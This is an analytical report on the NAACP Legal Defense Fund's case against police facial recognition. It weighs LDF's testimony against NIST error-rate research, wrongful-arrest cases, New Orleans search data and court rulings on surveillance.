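# The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's Opposition to Police Use of Facial Recognition

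## What is the Legal Defense Fund, and what has it said about police facial recognition?

The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, Inc. (LDF) is a civil rights law organization in the United States. Thurgood Marshall, later a Supreme Court justice, founded it in 1940. In testimony to the Maryland Senate, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2024) described itself as the country's oldest civil rights law organization. LDF opposes police use of facial recognition, software that identifies people from photos of their faces.

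LDF began as part of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), but despite the shared name, the two have been completely separate since 1957, according to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *LDF Sends Letter Expressing Concerns Over NYPD's Compliance with the POST Act*. Their positions on policing are similar, but a statement from one is not evidence of the other's views. In an undated resolution, *Facial Recognition*, the NAACP reaffirmed its support for a ban on the technology in criminal investigations and resolved to seek a ban on biometric surveillance in schools.

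LDF sues, testifies and publishes research. For example, it was co-counsel in *Davis v. City of New York*, a federal class action that challenged the New York Police Department (NYPD) for stopping and arresting public housing residents and their visitors for trespassing without enough suspicion. In 2023, LDF's research unit, the Thurgood Marshall Institute, published a study of how police responded to nearly 2,000 protests. On facial recognition, LDF has worked mainly through testimony and letters. These reflect its long experience of suing police departments, and they cover what officers do at least as much as what the software does.

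### How a police search works

A facial recognition search begins with a probe image, a photo of an unknown person that might come from a shop's security camera, a bystander's phone or a social media page. In a letter to a House subcommittee, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2021) objected that officers can submit any image, including artists' sketches and photos in which they have digitally added or altered facial features.

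Facial recognition software finds the face in an image and converts it into a long list of numbers called a template, which advocates often call a faceprint. Developers train the software to produce similar templates from photos of the same person and dissimilar ones from photos of different people. Blur, poor light and odd angles make this harder.

Next the software compares the probe's template with those in a gallery, the database of known faces. Many police galleries hold mugshots or driver's license photos. The company Clearview AI built a much larger gallery by copying more than 3 billion images from websites, according to the Brennan Center's *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology* (2021), a statement by a coalition that included LDF.

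The software gives each comparison a similarity score and returns a list of candidates, with the highest scores at the top. Police can ask for a fixed number of candidates or only for those above a threshold score. The coalition pointed out that Amazon had advised one police department to set no threshold, after saying publicly that police would be irresponsible to accept matches below 99 percent.

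A person then looks through the candidates and decides whether any of them is the person in the probe image. The reviewer may well be the same person who chose the photo, edited it and picked the settings. Detectives should treat a candidate who passes this review only as a lead, and test it against other evidence such as witnesses, phone records or an alibi.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after state police software wrongly matched him to a blurry store-camera image of a shoplifter. People had chosen the image and made the decision to arrest him. Police held Williams for nearly 30 hours, according to a letter to Congress that the ACLU (2020) and other groups signed.

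This kind of search is one-to-many matching, in which the software compares one probe image against a whole gallery. Unlocking a phone is one-to-one matching, in which the software checks a face against a single stored template. One difference is scale. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. That error rate poses little risk to a phone's owner, but a search through a gallery of a million strangers will produce about one false match on average.

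Three terms describe how such systems succeed and fail. Suppose police run 200 searches, and in 100 of them the person they want is in the gallery. The software finds that person 95 times, a true positive rate of 95 percent. The five misses are false negatives. In the other 100 searches, the person has no photo in the gallery, so the software should return no one. In ten of these it returns one stranger anyway. Each of those matches is a false positive, and the stranger may become a suspect.

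The 95 percent comes entirely from the first hundred searches, so a vendor could advertise it truthfully whether the second hundred produced ten false positives or sixty. Raising the threshold usually reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so neither figure is very useful alone. LDF mainly fears false positives, because they can put innocent people in jail. Yet the numerical standard it proposed in Maryland is a true positive rate of 98 percent for every demographic group.

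### LDF's statements from 2018 to 2026

LDF came to police facial recognition through a broader argument about New York City government's use of software. A 2018 city law, Local Law 49, set up a task force on automated decision systems, software that makes or helps make decisions for city agencies. In August 2018, an LDF lawyer, Marne Lenox, signed a joint letter advising the task force on such systems in general. Janai Nelson, then LDF's associate director-counsel, spoke at the task force's public forum on April 30, 2019, and the city's official report on the task force lists her among the expert panelists. According to StateScoop, a news site covering government technology, Nelson recommended changes to how city agencies, especially the NYPD, used automated systems.

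LDF briefly mentioned facial recognition in the written testimony it sent the task force on June 17, 2019, which appears in the AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation* (2019). It listed "Facial Surveillance" with license plate readers, predictive policing and social media monitoring as systems that the NYPD had adopted or considered without meaningful community involvement. LDF wanted the task force to recommend that the department publish a list of every system it used, planned or was developing, and keep the list current.

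In the same testimony, LDF called for a ban on using data from discriminatory enforcement in automated systems. Read literally, the ban could cover mugshots from unlawful arrests, although LDF's explanation was about algorithms that learn from biased data. In mid-2019, then, LDF treated facial recognition as one part of a larger complaint about secrecy and bias at the NYPD.

Other groups took a harder position before LDF did. On July 1, 2020, weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, dozens of organizations asked Congress in a letter to halt the use of facial recognition and stop funding it. LDF signed neither that letter nor a February 16, 2021 letter asking President Biden for a moratorium on federal use (Access Now, 2021). Both letters include the argument, which LDF soon made itself, that the technology would be dangerous even if it were accurate. LDF's absence from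 the letters does not show that it disagreed, since organizations stay off joint letters for many reasons.

Eight days after the Biden letter, LDF did join a coalition letter to the NYPD about the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, a 2020 New York City law. The Act requires the NYPD to publish a policy for every surveillance tool it uses, according to a press release from S.T.O.P. (2021), a New York group that campaigns against surveillance. Each policy must cover the tool's effects on different groups and how police collect, keep and share the data. The department released its first drafts on January 11, 2021. The public had 45 days to comment, and the final versions were due on April 11, according to the Brennan Center (2021), a law and policy institute at New York University.

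Facial recognition comes up repeatedly in the letter, which has 14 signers and was also published by the Brennan Center (2021). The signers complained that the draft policy on facial recognition contained no plan to prevent police from targeting activists, citing a Black Lives Matter activist whom the NYPD had apparently identified by combining facial recognition with social media monitoring. They also cited three known false arrests that followed incorrect matches. The department had said that its facial recognition did not use artificial intelligence or machine learning, which the signers called misleading and perhaps technically wrong. They wanted the names of vendors because outsiders cannot look up a product's known defects without knowing which product the police have bought.

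All of these requests were for fuller disclosure. The signers did not ask the NYPD to stop using facial recognition, which would have been an unusual request in a comment on draft policies. The next day, LDF and three other organizations submitted a separate comment on the NYPD's database of alleged gang members (Center for Constitutional Rights, 2021).

The call to end police use arrived on June 3, 2021, when LDF and 41 other groups issued their joint statement, *Civil Rights Concerns*. The NAACP is not on the list of signers. The coalition wrote that the most comprehensive remedy would be for police to stop using the technology entirely, and gave six reasons:

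1. Police will use even an unbiased system more heavily on Black and Brown communities. Searches of mugshot galleries will also tend to return people from those communities, because police arrest them disproportionately.
2. The technology erodes privacy. Galleries open to police may contain more than 133 million Americans, and software connected to live cameras could follow nearly anyone through public space.
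3. It can frighten people away from protests, political events and worship. During the 2015 protests over the death of Freddie Gray, Baltimore police used it to pick out people with outstanding warrants and arrest them in the crowd.
4. Defendants often never learn that police ran a search. To challenge one, they would need to know which system police used, what choices the operator made and which other candidates came back. Companies often resist such disclosure by claiming trade secrets.
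5. Companies and agencies use people's faces without their consent. Drivers who sat for a license photo did not agree to appear in criminal searches.
6. The software itself misidentifies Black, Asian and Indigenous people more often than others.

Public debate had mostly concerned inaccurate software, but the signers listed that problem last. They argued that better accuracy would not fix the basic problem, because the technology gives more power to institutions with a long record of racial discrimination.

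The 42 signers were a little less firm about the remedy than their opening suggests. Their conclusion recommended "a ban or moratorium". A ban forbids a use outright, while a moratorium suspends it for a set time or until some condition is met. A text with that many signers probably has to allow for both. They also insisted that any federal law leave state and local bans in place, which more than a dozen cities had passed by then.

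The June statement is a joint text, so it is weaker evidence of LDF's own thinking than the letter LDF alone wrote on July 20, 2021, to the House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on crime, terrorism and homeland security. The subcommittee had held a hearing on facial recognition a week earlier. LDF wrote that "law enforcement agencies should not be authorized to use facial recognition technology." The letter begins with history, from slave patrols to the enforcement of segregation, then turns to misidentification and the surveillance of Black and Brown neighborhoods. Two years earlier, LDF had wanted New York City's task force to recommend only that the NYPD publish a list of its systems and stop feeding them data from discriminatory enforcement.

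LDF's other full statement is its February 6, 2024, testimony against Maryland's Senate Bill 182 and the companion House Bill 338, which would have regulated police use of facial recognition rather than banned it. LDF repeated that lawmakers should prohibit that use. It reported that the number of people known to have been falsely accused because of the technology had reached six, all of them Black.

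The Maryland testimony also adds a set of minimum safeguards in case the legislature chose to regulate anyway. These seem to be a fallback rather than a retreat from LDF's 2021 position, since LDF still marked its testimony "Unfavorable" to the bill, and lawyers routinely ask for one result and then for the next best if they lose.

The 2024 testimony appears to be LDF's latest detailed statement on facial recognition. LDF has since continued to write about surveillance, including an article published on September 10, 2026, titled "Flock is Surveilling You, But That's Not the Worst Part". Flock Safety is a Georgia company, founded in 2017, best known for cameras that read license plates. *A Flock of Problems with Mass Surveillance* (De Dora and Villegas Bravo, 2026), published on the day of a Senate hearing about the company, reported that more than 130 cities in 20 states had ended their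 contracts with it by that September. The article's summary in the Legal Defense Fund's *Roundup* (2026) concerns street cameras and the ties between private companies and local officials. It does not mention faces, and license plate readers identify cars, so the article's title and summary do not show that LDF has taken a new position on facial recognition.

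## Does the research on error rates support LDF's case?

The research supports LDF's basic claim that many facial recognition systems wrongly match Black people more often than white people. It gives less support to LDF's figure for the size of that gap, which LDF has twice presented to lawmakers, because the figure comes from one-to-one matching, while police mostly run one-to-many searches.

In its 2021 letter, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF) wrote that facial recognition software often misidentifies or fails to recognize people with darker skin, women, and transgender and nonbinary people. One of the best-known studies LDF cited did not test facial recognition.

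### Software that guesses gender

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial software that labels a face as male or female. They collected official photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries that elect many women and whose people range widely in skin tone. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. They then ran the photos through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these error rates:

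| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

An error rate of 34.7 percent is very poor, since a coin toss would be wrong 50 percent of the time. The products' overall accuracy, between 88 and 94 percent, hid the problem. Bad photography does not explain much of it, because the photos were posed portraits and the pattern held within the South African members' photos, which were the most consistent in pose and lighting.

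But none of the products had to identify anyone. A gender classifier assigns one of two labels to a single photo, without comparing that photo with others. Software could label a woman as a man every time and still match her photos correctly. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work, and government researchers later complained that people were citing such studies as evidence about facial recognition.

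LDF can fairly infer from the study that companies were selling face software that worked badly for darker-skinned women, and that high average accuracy can conceal this. That is a strong reason to demand separate results for each group. But the study does not give an error rate for police searches. It also does not support LDF's point about transgender and nonbinary people, since it used only male and female labels and, as the paper acknowledges, did not address transgender identities.

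### The government's test of facial recognition

Much better evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition software. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, evaluated 189 algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos came from four government collections: US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

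The researchers found that error rates differed between demographic groups in most of the algorithms. The large differences were in false positives, whose rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In the application photos, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. In US mugshots, they were most common for American Indians, and rates were also raised for Black and Asian people. Women generally had more false positives than men. Some algorithms developed in China had low rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photos matters, although the researchers did not test causes.

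The gaps in false negative rates, by contrast, were usually smaller than a factor of three, and Black people had the lowest rate in one-to-one tests on mugshots. Anyone who claims that Black people are "misidentified" more often therefore needs to specify that they mean false positives.

For one-to-many matching, the researchers used only mugshots. In one experiment, they searched a gallery of 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women, all aged 20 to 40, and many algorithms produced about ten times as many false positives for the women as for the men at a fixed threshold. This is the study's most direct evidence of a risk in police searches, but it concerns Black women, and most of the people in the known wrongful arrest cases are Black men. The researchers also found that gaps in one-to-one matching usually appear in one-to-many searches, so Black men probably face a higher risk than white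 men in many systems too.

However, several developers, including Idemia and NEC, submitted one-to-many algorithms that showed no detectable gap in false positives between demographic groups. One of NEC's was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had tested.

### "Ten to one hundred times"

LDF wrote in 2021 that Black and Asian people may be 10 to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified, "depending on the algorithm used." It repeated the range in Maryland in 2024. The range comes from a finding about false positives in one-to-one matching, which NIST summarized in its news release on the study.

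NIST's comparison group was white people, not white men. LDF's mistake probably does not exaggerate the gap, since men tend to have fewer false positives than women. LDF also left out American Indians, who had the highest false positive rate in the mugshots, although the joint statement it had signed the month before mentioned Indigenous people.

The phrase "depending on the algorithm used" is accurate, but it doesn't make clear that the best algorithms for one-to-many matching had no gap that NIST could detect. A reader would naturally think that a good algorithm has a tenfold gap and a bad one a hundredfold gap. LDF could have made its point more safely by writing that many algorithms have large gaps, some have none, and the public often does not know which one the police are using.

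LDF was more careful in its 2024 testimony. It added the one-to-many finding about Black women and acknowledged in a footnote that more accurate algorithms should have smaller gaps, and that NIST had not tested photos from the internet or surveillance video.

The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, responded to the results by complaining of "misleading conclusions" and arguing that the technology worked far better across racial groups than the public had heard. That is a fair description of the leading products. But a police department normally runs one algorithm, and the accuracy of other products doesn't help its residents. Grother and colleagues similarly wrote that owners must know their own algorithm. LDF and its allies therefore had good reason for asking the NYPD to name its vendors.

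### What a higher error rate does to a search

A tenfold gap in one-to-one matching does not simply become a tenfold gap in a police search. Suppose police set a threshold and search a gallery of 100,000 people, and the suspect is not among them. Let *p* be the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly accepts. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that the search produces at least one false match is

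1 − (1 − *p*)^100,000.

At a false match rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one false match is about 10 percent. At one in 100,000, it is about 63 percent, and at one in 10,000, a false match is almost certain. The chance levels off as it nears 100 percent, but the expected number of innocent people matched keeps growing in proportion to the rate, from 0.1 to 1 to 10.

Large galleries therefore require extremely low error rates. To keep the chance of a false match at 1 percent in a gallery of a million people, the false match rate must be about one in 100 million. Police can get closer to that by raising the threshold, but they will then miss more true matches. With one algorithm that Grother and colleagues examined, cutting false positives to one search in 10,000 meant missing the right person half the time. They suspected that twins and other siblings were partly responsible,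 since relatives can look too similar for any practical threshold to separate.

The makeup of the gallery also matters, because people are most likely to be confused with others of their own sex, age and ancestry. If the higher rate of one in 100,000 applies only within the suspect's own group, and we ignore the much smaller risk from everyone else, a gallery with 10,000 people from that group has about a 10 percent chance of producing a false match. If heavier policing has put 30,000 of them there, the chance is about 26 percent with the same software. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency's running summary of its test results, warns that one-to-many searches will magnify a gap in error rates when the affected group is present in both the gallery and the searches. This is a better argument for LDF than the "ten to one hundred times" figure, because it connects the software's errors to whom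 the police have arrested.

These calculations are only a guide, because real comparisons are not fully independent and some software does not compare the probe with each photo in turn. A few algorithms in the 2019 study had false positive rates that barely changed with the size of the gallery. The only way to learn the error rate of such systems is to test actual one-to-many searches.

### Searches that always return someone

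All of this assumes that the software returns only candidates who score above a set threshold. If police instead ask for a fixed number of candidates, say 50, all 50 will be the wrong person if the person in the photo is not in the gallery, and 49 will be wrong if he is there and the software finds him. A better algorithm cannot change this, because the operator has asked for 50 names.

When a search returns a fixed list of candidates whatever their scores, the false positive rate is 100 percent for every group. Grother and colleagues therefore called gaps in the algorithm's false positives "immaterial" in this setting. This is a problem for LDF, because the range it quotes does not directly apply to such searches. It is equally a problem for a company that advertises a low false positive rate, because that rate depends on a threshold the police may have switched off.

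The person reviewing the list must then decide whether any candidate is a match. Research that the NIST team cited found that people vary widely in their ability to match faces, and that some do poorly even with time to look. The race and sex of both the reviewer and the faces can also affect the result. Displaying similarity scores may make the job harder, because many algorithms give wrong candidates higher scores in a search for a Black woman than in a search for a white man. It is uncertain whether this sways reviewers. An earlier study of fingerprint examiners found little sign that scores influenced them, but found that the order of candidates affected their mistakes.

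### Better software and bad photos

Defenders of police use can reply that the software has improved enormously, and they are right about the trend. The algorithms with no detectable gap in 2019 show that facial recognition need not be racially biased in its matching. For each one-to-one algorithm, NIST now lists the ratio between the highest and lowest false match rates across groups defined by region of birth, age and sex, in a table last updated in March 2025. A police department could use the table to rule out bad products, but it would still need one-to-many results for the system it planned to buy.

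The table's false match rates come from high-quality portraits, so they don't measure how a system performs on a blurry still from a shop's ceiling camera. NIST notes that false positive gaps appear even in pristine photos, often because the faces are similar, and that a shortage of some groups in the training data can contribute. Better cameras alone will therefore not remove these gaps.

The 2019 study suggests that photo quality can affect which groups have more false negatives. In mugshots, taken under standardized conditions, Black people had the fewest. In lower-quality border photos, false negatives were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The comparison is loose because the populations differ, but the researchers attributed the reversal to image quality. False negatives can also affect innocent people, because when a search that always returns 50 candidates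 misses the right person, everyone on the list is a wrong match.

Police have also used probes far worse than a blurry still. LDF's 2021 letter relied on research into police records that included some remarkable examples from New York:

- In 2017, detectives had a poor image of a man suspected of stealing beer. One of them thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. Police eventually arrested someone from the resulting list.
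- In another case, detectives searched Google for a Black male model and pasted his lips over a suspect's open mouth.
- They also combined photos of two different people into a single "virtual probe."

Facial recognition software cannot distinguish the original parts of an edited face from the added ones. LDF cited the researchers' warning that the software could return a match with a 95 percent confidence rating even though only 60 percent of the face might come from the original photo. A more accurate algorithm would not help, because it would only get better at matching the face it was given. If police submitted a photo of Woody Harrelson in place of a suspect's, it would find people who look more like Harrelson, not more like the suspect.

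Sketches are hardly more promising. In 2013, researchers at Michigan State University tested commercial software by using sketches to search a gallery of 10,000 faces. The software returned 200 candidates per search, and the right person was among them in only 4.1 to 6.7 percent of searches. Picking 200 faces at random would have included the right person 2 percent of the time. Algorithms have improved since then, but a sketch is still limited to what a witness remembered and an artist drew.

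These examples show what some departments did before mid-2019, though not how often they did it or how many still do. But they are a serious objection to the argument based on better software, because a laboratory test with good photos cannot measure the harm caused by bad or invented ones.

### The known wrongful arrests

The case of Robert Williams shows how human review can fail to catch a weak match. After the software wrongly linked him to an image from a store camera, Detroit police put his photo in a lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor, who picked him. She had watched the footage but had not seen the theft. Her choice added little independent evidence, because the software had already selected someone who resembled the man in the video.

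Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000. It also agreed that officers would no longer arrest people solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a lineup that followed directly from one. The city promised to review cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain arrest warrants.

In February 2024, LDF counted six false accusations, all against Black people, and Detroit police were responsible for three of them. Any such total is a minimum, and the count has since grown. A *Washington Post* investigation found at least eight wrongful arrests by January 2025, and that April, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, a Black man about eight inches taller than the suspect the victim had described.

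In its testimony, LDF gave good reasons to expect hidden cases. It cited a 2022 finding that only two states required police to tell defendants before trial about a facial recognition search. Between 90 and 95 percent of criminal cases end in plea deals, so no one may ever examine how police found the suspect.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because that would require the number of searches, the number that produced a wrong suspect, and the race of the people searched for. The available figures are incomplete. The NYPD made 2,878 arrests after facial recognition searches in its first five and a half years with the technology, and one Florida system handled about 8,000 searches a month. Neither figure shows how many matches were wrong, and many agencies do not keep close track of their searches.

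The missing figures also limit what the race of the six people can prove. If half of all searches were for Black suspects and the risk of a wrongful arrest were equal for everyone, the chance that all six victims would be Black would be less than 2 percent. If nine in ten searches were for Black suspects, it would be 53 percent. The second possibility is plausible. LDF cited a *Politico* investigation of New Orleans, where police used facial recognition disproportionately on Black people, made few arrests with it and had no known false arrests. LDF would object to that pattern of searches even if the software were equally accurate for all races.

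## Why does LDF oppose even an accurate system?

LDF's main objection applies even to accurate software. In its 2021 letter, LDF told Congress that facial recognition would be "still too dangerous" for police to use even if it accurately identified people of every race, ethnicity and gender.

LDF argues that police already stop, arrest and watch Black people more than other people, and that facial recognition adds to this by letting police identify more people with less effort. Equal error rates would not change where cities put cameras, whose mugshots fill the gallery or whom officers decide to search for.

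### Does a wider reach mean a wider gap?

LDF starts by citing court rulings and Justice Department investigations that found unlawful or discriminatory policing in several cities, including New York and Ferguson, Missouri. It also cites a Pew survey in which Black adults were about five times as likely as white adults to say police had unfairly stopped them because of their race. The investigations cover particular departments, and the survey measures what people believe about their stops, but this is still the best-supported part of the argument.

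A tool can extend policing without making it more unequal. Suppose police in a city arrest 300 Black people and 100 white people a year. If facial recognition raises both numbers by a fifth, to 360 and 120, the ratio stays at three to one, although the gap grows from 200 people to 240. The ratio would get worse only if police used the software more unevenly than their other tools.

LDF and its allies have good evidence that police use facial recognition unevenly across racial groups. The joint statement published by the Brennan Center cites a San Diego finding that police used it on communities of color up to 2.5 times as much as their share of the population would predict. LDF's letter cites Amnesty International research on New York, where cameras cluster in neighborhoods whose residents are 54 percent Black and 30 percent Hispanic. The letter also quotes a book's estimate that criminal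 databases in some cities include 80 percent of Black men. But these figures compare police activity with the population, so they do not show that facial recognition is more uneven than ordinary police work.

Even an accurate system could contribute to a feedback loop, which LDF's 2024 testimony describes by quoting the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine. Closer surveillance of a neighborhood can lead officials to label it a high-crime area, and the label then justifies more surveillance.

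LDF's argument is much stronger for minor offenses, such as blocking a road or missing a court date, where officers have the most discretion over whom to pursue. When a camera records a shooting, police do not choose the gunman's race, and finding him helps people in the neighborhood, who may well be Black too.

### The New Orleans records

New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020. The city council lifted the ban in July 2022, during a rise in violent crime, and soon after required police to report their searches. Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023) describes the first results.

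Officers requested 15 searches, 14 to identify a Black man and one to identify a Black woman. They canceled one after identifying the suspect by other means. The department refused another, about identity fraud, because its policy allowed searches only for violent crimes and missing people. The remaining 13 searches produced five matches, two of them "bad matches." In a third case, a homicide, police arrested someone else and noted that the matched man had not been in the area. The last two cases were still open, and police had arrested nobody the software had matched.

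LDF cited *Politico*'s conclusion from New Orleans that facial recognition amplifies the biases of the police who use it. Fifteen out of 15 is a lopsided figure, but a fair comparison requires data on the suspects in all the violent crimes that police could have used the software to investigate, which the published figures do not include. The 13 searches that led to no arrests also could not have done much to widen the racial gap in arrests. If anything, they suggest that tight rules can keep the technology's reach very small.

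Rafael Goyeneche, who leads a local crime watchdog group, made roughly this defense in Audacy's *Is NOPD's use of facial recognition software a bust*. He described the software as a last resort, limited to 47 violent offenses, and said the rules were why there had been no false arrests. The rules also slowed the work, because officers had to send each image to a state center, where two examiners had to agree on a match. A federal audit covering 2023 found that only one of 19 requests had produced a match that helped investigators, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*, and some officers had become reluctant to make requests.

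But the official figures left out a much larger system run by Project NOLA, a private nonprofit. Its cameras compare passing faces with a watch list, and the system sent live alerts to city police. Project NOLA's founder told Axios that the system had been active since 2022 (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the group has claimed a role in at least 34 arrests, a number that nobody can verify. The ACLU objected that city law still prohibited facial recognition as a surveillance tool and that officers rarely mentioned the matches in their reports.

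The police superintendent paused the alerts in April 2025, then asked the council to loosen the rules. That September, Project NOLA was still sending matches to state police and federal agencies. This episode supports LDF's case more than the 15 requests do, because officers got live matches from a private network even though the council had written strict rules and demanded data.

### Arrests and crime across cities

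One study has tested the link with arrests directly. In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared 1,136 US cities in 2016. To make the comparison fairer, they used what was known about each city to estimate how likely its police were to have facial recognition. They combined these estimates with a model of arrests, so the result could still hold if one of the two models was wrong. Cities whose police used facial recognition had higher Black arrest rates and lower white arrest rates, mainly among adults.

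LDF would predict this pattern, which meets the harder test because the ratio itself gets worse. But the method can adjust only for differences the researchers measured, and cities that buy surveillance tools may differ from others in unmeasured ways that also affect arrests. The fall in white arrests is also puzzling, because a tool that simply helped police find more suspects should not reduce arrests of anyone. Police may have shifted their attention, or the cities may have been less alike than they looked.

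Johnson and Johnson, who co-wrote the study, oppose a ban. In a later op-ed, they argued that the real problem is how police use the technology, and that their research shows it "saves lives" when police use it responsibly. If the technology does prevent killings, LDF has to weigh those lives against the harms of wider surveillance, and it does so in neither its letter nor its testimony. There is little other evidence of a benefit. A student thesis by Gao found less motor vehicle theft in Chicago where police used facial recognition more, but no correlation with homicide, robbery or assault, and a correlation in one city proves little either way.

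### Tracking and the Baltimore case

LDF also fears mass surveillance. If police connect facial recognition to thousands of street cameras, they can record where nearly everyone goes and whom they meet, without suspecting any of them of a crime. In its 2021 letter, LDF said this violates the Constitution and relied on *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had decided a month earlier.

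Baltimore police had hired planes to film the city from above. The court compared the program to "attaching an ankle monitor" to every person in the city. It held that using the footage was a search, because police could work out people's habits and associations from it, and that doing so without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment.

People appeared in the planes' footage as little more than dots, and police had to work out who they were from where the dots went. Facial recognition would remove that obstacle, so a network that logged named people across a city for weeks would be at least as intrusive. But street cameras have gaps in coverage that a plane overhead does not, and a court might treat a patchy record differently. The ruling also binds only federal courts in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

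Its reasoning barely applies to the usual police search. A detective who compares one shoplifting photo with a mugshot gallery learns someone's name but doesn't get a record of their movements over a month. Live alerts like those in New Orleans fall somewhere in between, because the cameras scan everyone but may report only people on a list.

The joint statement that LDF had signed in June 2021 was more cautious, saying it was "arguable" that persistent face tracking would be unlawful under *Carpenter v. United States*, the 2018 Supreme Court decision on police access to phone location records. The Baltimore ruling came three weeks later and gave LDF more reason to be confident. But the tracking argument supports a ban on continuous face surveillance much more clearly than a ban on every search.

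### Whom police searched for after the 2020 protests

LDF wrote that law enforcement had used facial recognition to target Black activists who criticized the police. It supported this partly with a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology*, published in June 2021, lists six agencies that ran searches on images from the protests and unrest after George Floyd's murder:

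| Agency | Its account of the searches |
|---|---|
| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives | Looked for one suspected lawbreaker, using another agency's system |
| Capitol Police | Looked for people who threatened a member of Congress and the member's spouse outside the White House |
| FBI | Asked the public for images of crimes and searched for the suspects |
| Marshals Service | Used a private provider in criminal investigations |
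| Park Police | Used an image from Twitter to look for a person who allegedly assaulted an officer |
| Postal Inspection Service | Used Clearview AI to look for suspects in crimes such as burglary, mail theft and arson |

All six agencies told GAO they had searched only for people suspected of breaking the law. LDF's footnote quotes GAO's sentence about assisting criminal investigations but leaves out the next sentence, which reports this. None of the six accounts mentions a suspect's race or politics, so they are poor evidence that the agencies targeted Black activists.

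These accounts also come from the agencies themselves, and GAO found that 13 of 14 agencies did not fully track the outside systems their employees used. One agency first said that its employees used none, then polled them and learned of more than 1,000 searches.

### Derrick Ingram

LDF's main example of an individual target is Derrick Ingram, a Black activist in New York. Police accused him of shouting through a megaphone into an officer's ear at a protest on June 14, 2020. Blavity's *NYPD raids home of BLM protester after tracking him down using facial* reports that more than 50 officers went to his home on August 7. Ingram refused to let them in without a warrant and streamed the standoff on Instagram. He reported drones, police dogs and two helicopters. The officers left after about five hours.

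They had come to arrest him for felony assault, the Atlanta Black Star reported. Ingram, who denied any assault, turned himself in the next day. The charge was reduced to a misdemeanor, then dismissed in May 2021, according to *The Room Where It Happened* (Green, 2021).

The NYPD confirmed that it had used facial recognition, calling it "a limited investigative tool." The software's importance is less clear than LDF suggested. Ingram later sued, and NewsOne's *Black Lives Matter activist sues NYPD claims cops stalked his Instagram* reported that, according to police notes cited in the lawsuit, the officer first found photos of him after her boyfriend searched Instagram for #blacklivesmatter. Facial recognition may have helped police identify him from photos they had already found.

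Ingram's case is a good example of what LDF fears from accurate systems, because nobody claims that the software picked the wrong man. But people decided to send 50 officers because of a megaphone, and they could have done so just as easily if a witness had given them Ingram's name.

### Policing at protests, and the fear of it

LDF has better evidence that police treat some protests differently. *Police and Protests*, a 2023 Thurgood Marshall Institute study by Sandhya Kajeepeta and Daniel Johnson, examined nearly 2,000 protests to compare police responses to racial justice protests and other protests in 2020. According to LDF's Maryland testimony, police came to racial justice protests more often, displayed more force once there and were more likely to make arrests. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for protesters' behavior, crowd size, time of day, police use-of-force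 policies and other factors.

The control for behavior matters most because it addresses the obvious objection that police were simply responding to more violent crowds, but it is only as good as the records of what happened at each event. The study measured police presence, force and arrests but not facial recognition, so LDF is making a reasonable prediction when it infers that police who already respond more heavily to racial justice protests will also search those protesters' faces more.

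LDF also warned that people will avoid protests if they expect police to identify them, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In 2015, Baltimore police used the technology to pull people with outstanding warrants out of a crowd, which gives anyone with a warrant a reason to stay home. LDF did not estimate in either of its statements how many people have stayed home for fear of being identified. It would be hard to count them, or to separate that fear from their fear of arrest or tear gas.

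### Should police ever search for a protester?

The Maryland bill that LDF opposed in 2024 barred police from using facial recognition on images of people engaged in constitutionally protected activity, including protest. It made an exception when police reasonably suspected that someone had committed, was committing or was about to commit a crime. LDF objected that the exception could cover a protester who loitered or ignored an officer's order. It wanted police never to use facial recognition on protesters, "even where a crime has been committed," because the criminal code is so broad.

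Read literally, this rule would also protect people who committed much more serious offenses than loitering. After the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, the Capitol Police used Clearview AI to generate leads, and two other federal agencies ran searches on request. The rioters had come from a political demonstration, and LDF's testimony does not define who counts as a protester. A state law would not have bound those federal agencies, but the same problem would arise if a crowd stormed Maryland's State House. Police could still use witnesses and ordinary detective work, but they would find fewer suspects or find them later.

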